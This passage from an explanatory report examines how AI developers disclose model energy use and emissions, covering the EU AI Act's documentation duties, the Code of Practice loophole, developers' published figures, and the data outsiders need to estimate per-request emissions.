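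More detailed rules are at an early stage. According to Bashir and colleagues, the Open Compute Project and the German research institute Fraunhofer IZM announced work on product category rules for data-centre equipment in December 2025. These rules could make hardware figures comparable but would not settle how to allocate training emissions. The Carbon Trust called for category rules for AI video generation in June 2026.

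### What the EU AI Act requires

*The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules in eleven jurisdictions and found that only the European Union requires developers to disclose the energy use of individual models. Most other rules apply to whole data centres. Japan, for example, sets a power usage effectiveness (PUE) target of 1.4 for 2030. Such rules can't distinguish a centre running light search software from one running reasoning models. California's law on AI training data doesn't cover energy or computing.

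Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date (Bundesnetzagentur, *Energy and resource efficiency*). This documentation must include the computing used for training and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" (European Union, 2024). Providers that don't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing used.

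The Act does not require providers to report carbon emissions or the impact of hardware manufacturing, and it sets no method of measurement. Providers of open-source models have lighter duties unless regulators class their models as a systemic risk, based mainly on the computing used to train them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Ebert and colleagues stress that only authorities bound by confidentiality see the documents, so researchers and customers have no access to them.

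The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while developers of earlier models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. All the models from before August 2025 in the earlier retirement table leave their providers' APIs before the 2027 deadline, so their developers may never have to document their energy use. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the energy documentation requirement or its deadlines.

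Most large developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Its documentation form also covers the computing used for inference. Ebert and colleagues consider this addition legally fragile because the provision behind it concerns only a model's development. Providers can leave the Code at any time and show their compliance with the Act in another way.

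The Code also lets a provider omit energy figures if it lacks "critical information" from the company that supplies its computers. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Member of the European Parliament, called this a loophole in a letter to the Commission in July 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025). He took the matter to the EU Ombudsman in October (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). The Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain the mismatch between the Code and the Act (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). Lagodinsky has a strong case, because the Act tells providers to make an estimate when they have no measurement, and a developer that rents GPUs can do so from how many it rented and for how long.

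The Commission could make the figures comparable by setting a method in a delegated act, a binding supplement to the law. A Commission official said in November 2024 that it could do this once it had a method, according to Euronews (2024). In spring 2026 it was still gathering evidence, including through a consultation with AI developers that had a 15 May deadline, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The study behind the consultation covers both training and use, and Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that it may lead to an energy and emissions label. The Commission must also report by August 2028 on progress towards technical standards for energy efficiency.

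### What developers publish

The law gives outsiders no data, so they depend on what developers choose to publish. The main disclosures covered so far are:

| Developer | Training | Use | Important gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama) | Emissions of each model's training | – | Experiments, number of requests |
| Allen Institute for AI (OLMo) | Electricity and emissions, including experiments | Simulated service only | Number of requests |
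| Mistral AI (Large 2) | One total for training and use | 1.14 grams per 400-token answer | Division of the total, number of answers |
| Google (Gemini) | – | 0.24 Wh per median prompt | Training, average energy, number of prompts |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | – | 0.34 Wh per average query, with no method | Training, requests per model |
| Anthropic (Claude) | – | – | All energy and emissions data |

Developers that publish the most about training their models often can't count the users, and most people use models from developers that publish little or nothing about training. OpenAI has published ChatGPT's total daily messages, but not how it divides them among its models. Meta has disclosed 8,930 tonnes of emissions from training Llama 3.1 405B, according to Raza and colleagues, but developers of open-weight models don't always publish this figure. Raza and colleagues list none for Mistral 7B,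 and they had to estimate the figure for DeepSeek-V3, at about 545 tonnes.

Carbon Trust asked all the leading developers of video models for data or methods and received no substantive reply. It suggests several reasons for their reluctance. There is no agreed method, so a company that counts its emissions thoroughly may look worse than a competitor that leaves some out. Journalists may take a figure out of context. Companies that run their models in someone else's data centre may not have the energy data.

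Without a common method, companies have reason to publish their assumptions along with their results. They can report GPU-hours and electricity use without deciding how to allocate them, so the lack of a method does not explain withholding those figures. Missing data from a data-centre operator is a more serious obstacle, but large customers could require the data in their contracts.

Another possible reason is trade secrecy. Ebert and colleagues reply that competitors could not work out a model's design from its energy use in service, because that figure also depends on batching, caching, cooling and many other things. This argument is convincing for a yearly total. Training energy reveals more, because a competitor that knows which chips were used can estimate the amount of computing from it, though outsiders already make such estimates. The number of requests is also commercially sensitive,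 because it shows how well a product is doing. Ebert and colleagues accept that companies may see detailed usage figures as sensitive, but consider the public interest more important.

### The figures an outsider needs

The formula that Fernandez and colleagues use needs emissions totals and lifetime requests. Ebert and colleagues would also require companies to publish where they run their models and how much energy use varies between requests. Six items would be enough for a reasonable estimate:

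| Figure | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| Electricity for the final run and, separately, for the rest of development | To calculate training emissions with and without experiments |
| Locations of training and inference, and any on-site power | To convert electricity into carbon |
| Type of hardware and hours of use | To add a share of embodied emissions |
| Total electricity for inference, by model | To find the average per request, which a median does not give |
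| Requests answered so far, by model | To spread the training emissions |
| Models and data shared with other models | To avoid counting emissions twice |

The request count should list cached answers, those reused from earlier requests, separately because they take very little computing. The provider would also have to update the count until it retires the model. Ebert and colleagues would require companies to publish yearly totals for each system and the detailed figures behind them. Customers could compare the totals, and researchers could check them against the detailed figures.

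Mistral's total for Large 2 is 20,400 tonnes, but the amount per answer depends heavily on a missing figure, the number of answers the model had given by January 2025. If it had given 1 billion answers of 400 tokens, use would account for 1,140 tonnes, and the rest would come to about 19 grams per answer. With 5 billion answers, the rest would come to about 3 grams per answer.
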